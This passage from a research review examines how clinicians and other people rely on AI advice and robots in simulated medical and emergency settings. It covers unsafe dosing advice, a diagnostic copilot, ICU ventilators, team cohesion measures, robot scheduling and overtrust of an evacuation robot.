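Those 19 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor, the mannequin or the explanations, which were supposed to help them spot bad advice. The finding about explanations is weak, because each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few physicians to detect such a difference reliably. Physicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they looked at them, so a questionnaire alone would have given a misleading picture of their use.

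The physicians may have rejected unsafe doses mainly by comparing them with the dose they had just chosen. If so, the experiment supports asking physicians for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice, although it had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. This worked in two of 38 cases (5%), both with junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe dose and then accepted it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 18%. A consultant who outranks the physician might also be more persuasive than a nurse reading from a script.

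### What these rates would mean on a ward

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dose recommendations and 1% of them are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, the result would be:

| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsafe recommendations | about 8 | about 2 |
| 990 safe recommendations | about 287 | about 703 |

Only about one stop in 36 would prevent an unsafe dose. If requests for senior help also counted as stops, only about one unsafe dose would be missed, but at least 356 safe recommendations would end in a stop or a call to a senior. A better AI would hardly reduce this burden. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians would still stop about 290 safe ones, because most stops come from disagreement about the right dose.

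The calculation assumes that physicians would behave the same way when errors are rare. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe and the doses were extreme. The researchers also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Each time, they asked whether the physician would stop the dose, which is a prompt to check, and the physicians were under no time pressure.

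On a ward, physicians used to reliable advice may be less wary. If they stopped only half of the unsafe doses, five of the ten would reach patients. They would probably stop fewer safe doses too, so both the burden and the protection could decrease.

Simulation is poorly suited to measuring this change. At an average of 5.4 minutes per scenario, showing a physician 100 safe recommendations before an unsafe one would take nine hours. The experiment provides stronger evidence that most physicians can recognise an extreme dose than that they would keep watching for one.

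### A diagnostic copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI advice given while the doctor was still questioning the patient, in a web-based clinic instead of a mock ward. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a copilot built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and suggested examinations.

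After adjustment, doctors with the copilot included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right 9.2 points more often, but that gain could be due to chance (−1.0 to 20.1). Consultations took about 35 seconds longer.

The copilot also ran in the other 120 consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI on their own. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's top suggestion.

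| Copilot's leading suggestion | Doctor could not see it | Doctor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors made the same error as the copilot in 40% of cases even when its wrong suggestion was hidden from them, presumably because the cases were misleading. When they saw the suggestion, the rate was 57%. Without the hidden-copilot comparison, all 29 matches with a wrong suggestion might have looked like overreliance, but only the difference between the two rates is a sign of it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance.

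Seeing a suggestion raised the doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. If these figures are roughly right, the doctors hardly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, and they gained overall because the copilot was right in 62% of consultations. Doctors who used a less accurate copilot in the same way could lose more than they gained.

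The benefit in an ordinary clinic is probably smaller, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The author affiliations also include the copilot's manufacturer. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did 8 points worse with the copilot (−16 to −1). However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that unaided doctors got right, so some cases will have counted as easy because those doctors were lucky, which would make the copilot look worse.

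### Who knows what, and who speaks up

The family doctors worked alone, but in an intensive care team each member has part of the information the team needs. A nurse may remember when the patient's heart rhythm changed, and the ventilator may store an hour of lung readings. Transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what, helps members find this information quickly. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, members of many human teams overlook their colleagues' expertise.

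Someone has to mention the information as well as find it. Speaking up means voicing a doubt or contradicting what a colleague is saying or doing. People often hold back because they fear embarrassment or conflict, especially with someone senior. The team also depends on somebody to read out what a ventilator shows.

In *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, working in 45 teams of four. Each team treated one simulated patient with a heart attack, a collapsed lung after an injury, or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusts breathing support to measurements such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. Every participant had used it for at least six months.

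A trained observer coded 9,850 events in the videos, such as consulting the ventilator, asking a colleague for information, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up. Two intensive care doctors separately scored each team's diagnosis and treatment.

Teams with higher scores did not consult the ventilator significantly more often than the others, so the researchers looked at what happened after each consultation. They used lag sequential analysis, which counts how often one kind of event directly follows another and compares the count with what chance would produce. Suppose speaking up makes up 5% of all events and a group of teams consults the ventilator 200 times. By chance, someone would speak up directly after about 10 of those consultations. If someone does so after 20, the z-value, which measures how far a count is from chance, is above 3. A z-value above 1.96 means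 the sequence is significantly more common than expected by chance, and one below −1.96 means it is significantly rarer.

| Sequence | Higher-scoring teams | Lower-scoring teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consults ventilator, then new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consults ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asks colleague, then new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asks colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

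In the better teams, members often raised a new idea or a challenge after looking at the ventilator. One participant rejected a colleague's diagnosis because the ventilator showed breaths that were far too small. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to object when the evidence comes from a machine. They warn that clinicians who hide behind the technology may stop voicing their own doubts.

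In both groups, asking a colleague led directly to either less often than expected by chance. Clinicians often ask several questions in a row, and the analysis covered only the next event, so a hypothesis that came after the third question would not count as following the first. The result therefore need not mean that colleagues discourage ideas.

The design cannot show that consulting the AI made teams better. The researchers divided the teams at the median score, so two teams with almost the same score could end up in different groups. They then tested each group separately. A rough comparison of the two groups' z-values supports a real difference for speaking up, but not for new hypotheses, where the z-values (3.01 and 1.55) are too close.

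No one assigned some teams to consult the ventilator and others to ignore it, so skilled teams may have both given better treatment and had more attention to spare for the ventilator. The three emergencies could also distort the comparison if one was easier to treat and gave teams more reason to check the ventilator, since that would raise both the scores and the number of productive consultations. To test the effect of the AI itself, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to the adaptive ventilator or to an ordinary one, which also displays the size of each breath.

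### When a chatbot joins the team

Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, randomised eight teams of final-year students in Finland, four of which could consult ChatGPT-4o mini on a laptop. The teams worked through 18 injury scenarios using mannequins and simple models. In three scenarios, every team with the chatbot answered wrongly, while between half and all of the other teams were right. The teams with the chatbot did better in one other scenario, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arms.

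Facilitators noticed that students with the chatbot often turned to the laptop or read its answers silently instead of discussing the case. They rated these teams' teamwork at 3, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and gave all four teams without the chatbot a 5. The difference was not statistically significant, and the facilitators knew which teams had the chatbot. The students also used a small, free model, which made several factual errors in Finnish. More experienced clinicians with a stronger model might do better, but the loss of discussion is worrying because a team would find such errors by discussing the case.

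Experienced doctors also found a chatbot hard to use in an emergency. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026), 12 specialists in childhood diabetes each led the treatment of a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A GPT-4 chatbot with the latest guidelines and a calculator advised them throughout. The paper's title describes AI as "not ready to lead" such treatment, although the chatbot only advised in this study.

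On a scale from −3 to 3, the specialists rated the chatbot 1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. They said it added to their mental load because they had to enter data, read long answers and check them while treating the child. The simulation had no comparison group, and the paper reports no treatment results, so the study can't establish whether the chatbot made care safer.

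Monzani and colleagues attribute the failure to missing context. For example, damaged red cells in a blood sample release potassium, so the laboratory can report a higher level than the child actually has. A team that trusted the result might hold back potassium that the child needs. A newer model might prompt the team to say whether the sample was damaged, but somebody would have to stop and answer.

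### Prompts that the whole team can see

InterFACE-AR is a system for teams treating cardiac arrest in children. The team leader and the nurse preparing drugs wear headsets that show the prompts for their own role, and a large wall screen shows everyone the current and next steps. The system follows a fixed resuscitation guideline, without machine learning, and updates when another nurse records each action on a tablet.

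In Geneva and Calgary, nine teams treated a simulated child with this system and nine with the usual pocket card (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest*). The first dose of adrenaline came 17 seconds earlier on average with the system, but the interval for this difference ran from 51 seconds earlier to 17 seconds later. Repeat doses were better timed with the system, with two of 19 falling outside the recommended gap of three to five minutes, compared with nine of 21 with the card.

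In the same simulations, *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system* (Cheng, Manzano et al., 2026) found that team leaders rated their workload 15 points lower on a 100-point scale when they used the system (interval 5 to 27). Reviewers who watched the videos scored teamwork at 39.2 out of 54 with the system and 35.8 without it. However, the reviewers could see the headsets, and four of the leaders who used the system were resuscitation instructors, compared with one in the other group.

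Unlike the chatbot, the system doesn't require anyone to write a question or judge a long answer, and colleagues can see on the wall screen when a step is late. But it depends on what the nurse enters on the tablet. If she forgets to record a dose of adrenaline, the system could prompt the team to give it again, much as an outdated blood pressure reading misled the doctor in the vasopressor example.

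The teamwork score comes from TEAM, a rating scale for human resuscitation teams. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, point out that such scales do not capture whether clinicians trust an AI appropriately or override it well. A team could communicate clearly, share out its tasks and score highly while giving a wrong dose that an AI recommended.

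## Questionnaires and other measures of team cohesion

Observers use the TEAM scale to record what they see a team do. Cohesion is harder to observe, so researchers usually measure it by asking members how strongly they agree with statements about their team.

Team cohesion consists of task cohesion, which is a shared commitment to the team's goal, and social cohesion, which is members' liking for one another and for the group. Either can exist without the other. For example, nurses can be united in preventing infections without being friends.

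More cohesive human teams tend to perform better, but the link is modest. According to UC San Diego's *Team cohesion*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and Copper found a small relationship that came largely from commitment to the task. According to *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, a later meta-analysis of 195 results, inconsistent definitions and measures still make the link hard to interpret. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) also cites evidence that success makes teams more cohesive, so a surgical team may grow close because its operations go well.

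### Cohesion in models of teamwork

In 1964 the psychologist Joseph McGrath described teamwork as a sequence of inputs, processes and outcomes. An organisation supplies people and equipment, the people interact, and their interactions produce results. In 2005 Ilgen and colleagues revised this into the input-mediator-output-input (IMOI) model. *State of science* (Roberts, Webster and colleagues, 2021) explains that the middle step now includes both processes and emergent states, which are conditions such as trust and cohesion that develop while people work together. Outputs also become inputs to the next round of work.

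Suppose an intensive care unit introduces a sepsis alert. The inputs include the staff, their experience and the software. In the first week the alert raises several false alarms, and nurses and doctors argue about whether to act on them. The arguing is a process, and the mistrust that results is an emergent state. One output is that a patient gets antibiotics late, which staff remember when they start the next shift.

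Better emergent states do not guarantee better outcomes. Roberts and colleagues describe a study by Stanton and Ashleigh, who followed four energy industry teams for several months. How a team was organised had the largest effect on its processes and emergent states, but no effect on its outcomes.

Roberts and colleagues judged that the IMOI model would need significant development before it could describe teams with non-human members. Korentsides, Miller and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to critical care in *An IMOI model for human-AI teams in critical care settings*. The emergent states are probably the hardest part to adapt. The sepsis software is clearly one of the inputs, and its alerts are part of the team's communication, but it is not obvious how software could share in the team's cohesion.

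### What cohesion means when one member is a machine

A machine that keeps working, such as a ventilator running all night, isn't showing loyalty in the way a nurse does by staying late to help a colleague. One response is to define cohesion by how people perceive the team, which doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, take a similar approach to measuring the feeling of being a team. People use their Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate how well an AI cooperated during one task, and their Teaming Perception Scale to report whether they feel that they and the AI are a team, including how much each side contributed. Across three studies with 409 people, which involved a card game, an LLM and a decision-support system, both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. Attig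 and colleagues argue that people can feel they are in a team with an AI only if they see it as pursuing goals and making decisions. A doctor might therefore feel part of a team with an assistant that discusses a case, but probably not with a risk score.

Designers may have little control over whether people see an AI as a teammate or a tool. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI, which a short text presented as one or the other. The text made no significant difference to how they saw the AI. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 29.

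People who saw the AI more as a teammate reported more cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80, but Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two questionnaires may measure much the same thing. One contained statements such as "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the other contained statements such as "I have a good relationship with the AI". They also suggest that companies strengthen cohesion by promoting trust in AI teammates. In a hospital, promoting trust in this way could increase automation bias.

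Another approach is to measure cohesion only among the people and judge the AI by its effect on them. An experiment in *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming* comes close to this. Sixty-seven pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes, then for another 20 minutes with a third member, who was either a person or an AI. RC Trust's *When AI joins a team* (2026) describes the tasks as creative brainstorming. Teams with an AI reported less cohesion and a weaker sense of being a group. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without embarrassment, did not differ significantly.

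The lower cohesion could mean that the two people felt less close to each other, or only that neither felt close to the AI. Participants identified less with the AI than with their human teammate, which explains at least some of the drop. On a ward, a weaker bond between two nurses could make them slower to help or warn each other, while not feeling close to the software might do no harm. Researchers therefore need separate questions about colleagues and about the AI.

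Reserving the word "cohesion" for people is more useful for safety. A hospital would then ask whether nurses and doctors still cover for each other after the software arrives, and would not count fondness for the software as a benefit. It would have to ask its own staff, because findings may not carry over between types of team, as Hughes and Habli warn, and a brainstorming group is very different from a night shift.

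### The US Army's cohesion scale

The US Army Research Laboratory included the machine in the team. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, describe how the laboratory and the military academy at West Point developed a questionnaire for teams of people and autonomous systems:

1. **Writing the items.** The researchers adapted 134 statements from existing questionnaires. These covered commitment to the task, the structure of the group, relationships between members, resilience, and complementarity. In this scale, complementarity means members' belief that their skills make up for one another's weaknesses, and not that the team outperforms its best member.
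2. **Expert review.** Eleven specialists rated each statement as unsuitable, important or extremely important. If n of N experts choose the top rating, the statement scores (n − N/2) / (N/2). The cut-off was 0.59, so a statement needed the top rating from at least nine of the 11. This left 82 statements.
3. **Online validation.** The pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions, so 294 West Point cadets took part online. They read short descriptions that asked them to imagine belonging to a team of people and robots, then watched clips of cohesive and uncohesive teams and rated each team. The clips came from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*, because few real teams of this kind exist.

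In a good set of statements, the answers had to agree with one another. The statements also had to mean the same thing to cadets whether the team on screen was cohesive or not. Otherwise, a difference in scores could reflect a change in how cadets read the statements. Finally, the statements had to be related to an established cohesion questionnaire without duplicating it.

Nine of the 82 statements survived:

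| Dimension | What the surviving statements cover | Statements kept | Gap between cohesive and uncohesive clips, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Members' skills fit together and offset weaknesses | 4 | 1.35 |
| Morale | Members' feelings about being in the team | 3 | 1.61 |
| Leadership | Leaders understand what the team can do | 1 | 2.11 |
| Perceived efficacy | The team learns from the challenges it faces | 1 | 1.51 |

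The efficacy result is doubtful. In their detailed analysis, Neubauer and colleagues give the 1.51 figure for a different dimension, shared language, and write that the efficacy statement failed the strictest test of consistent meaning. They still recommend the statement in their summary. Berg, Neubauer and colleagues, who studied the same cadets, also recommend it in *Psychometric Properties of Team Resilience and Team Complementarity*.

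The statements about task commitment, social cohesion, exclusivity, pride, belonging, attraction to the group, team learning and flexibility did not measure well, but those about shared language passed some tests. Answers to the three best social statements were almost perfectly consistent with one another (0.95 out of a maximum of 1), but the statements' meaning shifted between clips. They also did not group with the social statements in the established questionnaire, which psychologists first wrote for sports teams. The cadets' answers to that questionnaire did not fit its three published dimensions.

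This result is awkward for a cohesion scale, because cohesion means commitment to the task and to each other. The strongest remaining dimension, complementarity, is about skills. A surgeon could agree that a milling robot makes up for the limits of a human hand without feeling any bond with it.

The cadets also only watched the teams on video and did not belong to them. One retained statement is that teammates rely on the respondent's skills, but the cadets had no skills that a cartoon team could rely on. They had not depended on a robot, covered for a tired colleague or dealt with the consequences of a mistake. The clips could show whether people recognise a cohesive team from outside, but not whether members of a real team would answer in the same way.

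Boredom may have affected the answers too. Each cadet gave 344 ratings, rating 82 statements twice and the ten established ones 18 times. Nearly a quarter of the cadets rated the uncohesive teams as highly as the cohesive ones, or higher. Each dimension also had its own clips, which may account for differences between dimensions. Neubauer and colleagues recommend using fewer statements, one scenario for all of them, perhaps more than 500 respondents, and a different questionnaire for comparison. Soldiers or nurses who have worked with the same machine for months would provide a better test than more people watching clips.

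### Measures that do not ask for opinions

Researchers can also observe team members' behavior, for example by recording a team at work and counting who speaks to whom. If a doctor, two nurses and a chatbot exchange 100 messages and 90 of them pass between the doctor and the chatbot, the nurses are contributing little, even if everyone later describes the team as close. Such a count could have detected the change among the Finnish students who read a chatbot's answers silently instead of discussing the case.

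The US Army has tried several such measures on crews that operate armed robotic vehicles. Milner, Seong and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics*, put pairs of cadets in a driving simulator with a veteran commander. From a command vehicle, each crew directed a robotic vehicle on a gunnery range and found and engaged targets. The researchers collected questionnaires, recordings of communication, performance scores and physiological data. They concluded that performance, behaviour and physiology may help to reveal trust and cohesion. This supports further investigation of these measures but does not validate them.

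*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues) studied live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Crews often reached qualifying scores but reported only low to moderate trust. Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training on the automated systems. Higher-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing.

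These measures avoid the biases of questionnaires, but they are harder to interpret. A soldier who steers by hand may feel no bond with the team, or may sensibly distrust an early prototype. Two nurses who rarely speak may be avoiding each other, or may know each other's habits so well that they don't need to talk. Formal speech was associated with better gunnery, but that doesn't show that it is a sign of cohesion.

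Researchers need another measure of cohesion to show that a pattern of speech measures it, and the questionnaires are not yet good enough for that. Performance is a particularly poor substitute, because researchers who treat a high score as a sign of cohesion can no longer test whether cohesion improves scores. Roberts and colleagues recommend combining members' own reports, observers' ratings, records of events and automatic recordings, which would at least show where the measures disagree.

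### When feeling like a team and performing well diverge

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared all-human teams, teams of two people and one AI, teams of one person and two AIs, and all-AI teams in the NeoCITIES simulation, where team members manage a city's emergencies by sharing out scarce resources before time runs out. The researchers scored each team and measured perceived team cognition, meaning how far members feel that they share an understanding of the task and of each other. People report this in the same way as cohesion, though the two are different.

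The all-AI teams performed best and the all-human teams worst. But among teams that included people, perceived team cognition was highest in the all-human teams and 58% lower in the mixed ones. It did not predict performance.

A manager who chose teams by questionnaire scores would therefore have picked the type that performed worst. The most likely explanation is that the AIs were better at this task, so replacing a person with an AI raised the score regardless of how the remaining people felt. That may not hold in a hospital, where the task has fewer fixed rules and staff often have to catch a machine's mistakes. A member's sense of shared understanding may matter more there, but this was not tested in NeoCITIES.

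The experiment does not show that communication is unimportant. *Let's Think Together!*, a study of three-member teams in the same simulation, found that human-AI teams benefited in particular from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. An AI on a ward could do both, for example by stating that it is aiming for a mean blood pressure of 65 and has just recommended a higher dose.

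### Does cohesion make care safer?

No published study appears to have measured both the cohesion of a human-AI team and the harm it caused or prevented, whether in medicine or in robotics. The nearest evidence comes from hospital staff working without AI, and most of it concerns teamwork more broadly:

- *Safety attitudes in hospital emergency departments* describes a survey of 98 nurses and 26 doctors at a Danish hospital. Staff reported more adverse events where they rated the team climate as poor.
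- *The Association Between Nurses' Perceptions of Teamwork and Nurse and Patient Outcomes* reviews studies in which nurses who rated teamwork highly also had better attitudes to patient safety (a correlation of 0.45 in one study) and rated higher on safety competency (0.23 to 0.50).
- *Correlation between the quality of nursing handover, job satisfaction, and group cohesion* does concern cohesion itself, among psychiatric nurses, but handover quality is only one step towards patient safety.

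These are correlations. In the Danish survey, poor teamwork may have caused the adverse events, or the events may have damaged teamwork. An overstretched department would probably have both worse teamwork and more adverse events. Counts of reported events are also ambiguous, because staff who trust one another may report mistakes that a fearful team would hide.

High cohesion could make care less safe. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe how close groups suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Suppose a popular consultant accepts an AI's recommendation to raise a dose, and a nurse thinks the new dose is too high. In a close team, the nurse may feel disloyal objecting. If everybody stays silent, each person may take the others' silence as agreement, even if the others haven't assessed the dose.

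Treating the AI as a valued teammate could add to the problem, because staff may give it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague, and become reluctant to override it.

The effect probably depends on the kind of cohesion. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* describes researchers who expected commitment to the task to help performance and thought social closeness might reduce it. A nurse committed above all to the patient's recovery has a reason to object to a wrong dose, but wanting to keep the team friendly is a reason to stay quiet. A questionnaire that combines both kinds of cohesion into one score could rate a nurse with the first motive the same as a nurse with the second. In the Swiss intensive care simulation, members of the better teams were more likely to speak up after consulting the ventilator, but the study did not test whether cohesion encouraged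 them.

Researchers could test this on a simulated ward. They would measure task cohesion, social cohesion and psychological safety in teams that already work together, have the AI recommend a dangerous dose to each team, and count how often somebody other than the prescriber objects. The next section describes laboratory experiments on how a robot's behaviour changes the way people in a group treat one another.

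## Experiments with human-robot teams

In 2020 Margaret Traeger and colleagues reported an experiment in which 51 groups, each of three people and a robot, played 30 rounds of a cooperative game. In some groups the robot made vulnerable remarks after a round, such as admitting a mistake, and in others it made neutral remarks or stayed silent. People who heard the vulnerable remarks talked to one another substantially more, shared the conversation somewhat more evenly and thought better of their groups. A robot's behaviour can therefore change how its human teammates treat each other. But the game involved no danger, so the experiment cannot show whether people who talk more would also warn each other of hazards.

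### How researchers test human-robot teams

Most experiments on human-robot teams use one of four settings:

- **A shared task in the laboratory.** People and a robot do a job together, such as assembling parts, and researchers vary one condition at a time.
- **A simulated robot.** People meet the robot on a screen or in virtual reality, so researchers can stage a fire or a collision without risk.
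- **A robot in a real workplace.** Staff use the robot amid noise and interruptions, but usually only a few people take part and there is no comparison group.
- **A surgical robot on tissue.** The robot works on removed organs or anaesthetised animals. This tests whether the machine can do the work, but often not how well the surgeon supervises it.

In some experiments, a hidden researcher controls a robot that appears autonomous, so that every participant sees the same behaviour. This is a fair way to study how people respond to robots, but it cannot show how often an autonomous robot would make mistakes.

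### Letting a robot assign the work

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) tested who should schedule a team's tasks. Each of 24 participants worked with a wheeled robot and a human assistant, played by a researcher. The team had to fetch, check and build eight kits of parts for a Lego model. The robot could only fetch. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

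Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. The arrangements differed only in who assigned tasks to team members, because the robot's software always decided the order of the tasks.

| Who assigned the tasks | Time to make the schedule | Time to do the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant chose their own tasks, robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
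| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Robot control saved 347 seconds compared with full human control, 285 from faster scheduling and 62 from faster work. Participants made each kind of schedule only once and would probably have become quicker with practice. A factory that makes one schedule per shift would benefit mainly from the faster work, while a ward that reassigns staff all day would benefit from both.

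In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing control. One participant wrote that planning for three workers "was a headache for me". A minority disagreed, and one called it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Some suggested that the robot should assign tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

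People may have given up control easily because little depended on it. They were building Lego for about 15 minutes, and nobody had to answer for a bad schedule. A senior nurse who coordinates a ward would be giving up part of the job, and would probably still be responsible if the robot left a sick patient without a nurse. The researchers had also timed each person on each kit beforehand, so the software had those times to work with.

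In a second experiment, a human co-leader replaced the robot and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same software made the schedule. Participants who chose their own tasks alongside the robot took on 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those who did so alongside the person took on 11% less. If nurses did the same with a robot, they could end up overloaded while the robot stood idle. But the two experiments used different participants, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

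Participants felt that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and understood them more than the robot did. But a co-leader's authority over the schedule changed participants' opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person. People may therefore accept a robot because it is useful, even if they do not warm to it.

### A robot that advises nurses and doctors

On a labour ward, a resource nurse assigns nurses to patients and patients to rooms. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested software that advises on these decisions. They delivered the advice through either a computer or a small humanoid robot to test whether clinicians rely more on advice from a machine with a body.

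The software learned from more than 3,000 decisions that seven resource nurses made in a simulated ward. It compared each assignment a nurse made with the possible assignments the nurse had passed over, and learned to predict which of any two a nurse would prefer. For good advice, it recommended the assignment that won the most of these comparisons, and for bad advice, the one that won the fewest. Some bad advice was impossible to follow, such as moving a patient into an occupied room, and some was merely unwise, such as giving a new patient to a busy nurse while another was free.

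"Good" advice here means advice that resembles what experienced nurses do. Obstetricians and labour ward staff reviewed what the software had learned, but the study could not show that following its advice would make patients safer.

Twenty-four other doctors and nurses then played the resource nurse in four ten-minute rounds, each covering four hours on the ward. They got advice from the robot in two rounds and from the computer in the other two. Both spoke the advice in the same synthetic voice and showed it as text, and the robot also gestured. Participants could accept or reject a suggestion only after the voice had finished. The advice was either good or bad throughout a round, and nobody told them which.

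| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90%) | 26 of 204 (13%) |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (87%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

The clinicians distinguished good advice from bad much better than the family doctors using the diagnostic copilot, who followed right and wrong suggestions to a similar degree. This is probably partly because a clinician can see from the ward plan that a suggested room is occupied, while a wrong diagnosis may look plausible, and partly because a whole round of bad advice gives people a chance to notice that the adviser is unreliable.

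The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to either rate, but a harmful effect is still possible. A rough 95% interval for the difference in accepting bad advice runs from 3 percentage points lower with the robot to 9 points higher. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each clinician gave about 35 answers and one person's answers tend to be similar. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.22 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer. Participants found the robot more sociable and more like a possible friend, but in this group liking the adviser did not noticeably increase reliance on it.

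Gombolay and colleagues also conclude that the robot's presence helped people adjust when the quality of the advice changed. They base this on a comparison between clinicians in a second round of bad advice and clinicians who had just moved from good advice to bad. With the computer, the first group accepted 6.7% of the bad suggestions and the second accepted 17.6%. With the robot, the rates were 9.6% and 14.3%.

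Only the increase with the computer was significant in the one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The conclusion also depends on the increase being larger with the computer than with the robot, and with so few answers that difference could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians showed the same pattern with both advisers, and it matters more for safety. Those who had just had two rounds of good advice accepted 16 of the next 100 bad suggestions, then 8 of 107 in the following round. The drop is just within what chance could produce, but it suggests that people take a while to notice when a reliable adviser becomes unreliable. On a ward, the first few errors after a software update might therefore be the most dangerous.

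The researchers then took the robot to a real labour ward for three hours. In the simulation, the software had data on the state of every room, but on the ward the robot had to read a handwritten whiteboard through its camera. It had recognised about 84% of handwritten names in earlier tests, so a person had to confirm what it read. Three members of staff asked the robot ten questions in total. Seven exchanges worked, and the other three failed because of background noise.

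The confirmation step is a sensible division of work. If the robot misread a nurse's name, it could give advice based on wrong information about the ward, just as the dosing AI in the earlier example gave advice based on an out-of-date blood pressure. But confirming adds a task for the nurse the robot is supposed to help.

### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

Clinicians rejected most of the robot's bad advice, but in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found the opposite among volunteers in a simulated fire. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which first led each participant to a meeting room. It performed badly on the way for half of them.

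According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot's faults included going into the wrong room and driving in circles. While the participant read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

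All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. Because the sample was small, the true share of people who would follow it could still be as low as about 87%. The project tested 42 people in total, and some of the others met a robot that made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. People questioned the robot's directions only in those cases, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

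Some participants may have had good reasons to trust the robot. The way they had come in was full of smoke, so leaving by another exit made some sense, and they may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. But neither explanation fits the dark, blocked room well, because people could see a reason to doubt the robot there.

The volunteers, most of them students, had much less information to work with than the clinicians on the simulated labour ward. They did not know the building and had to decide amid smoke and noise, whereas the clinicians understood the work and could check the advice against the ward plan. Hospital patients and visitors are likely to resemble the volunteers. They are less likely than nurses to catch a robot's errors, so a robot that guides visitors needs stricter checks than one that advises nurses.

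This behaviour is hard to study. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. An unconvincing fire may therefore make people look more careful than they would be in a real one. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, explains that it is difficult to stage a convincing fire for people who know they are in an experiment, and describes virtual reality as an alternative.

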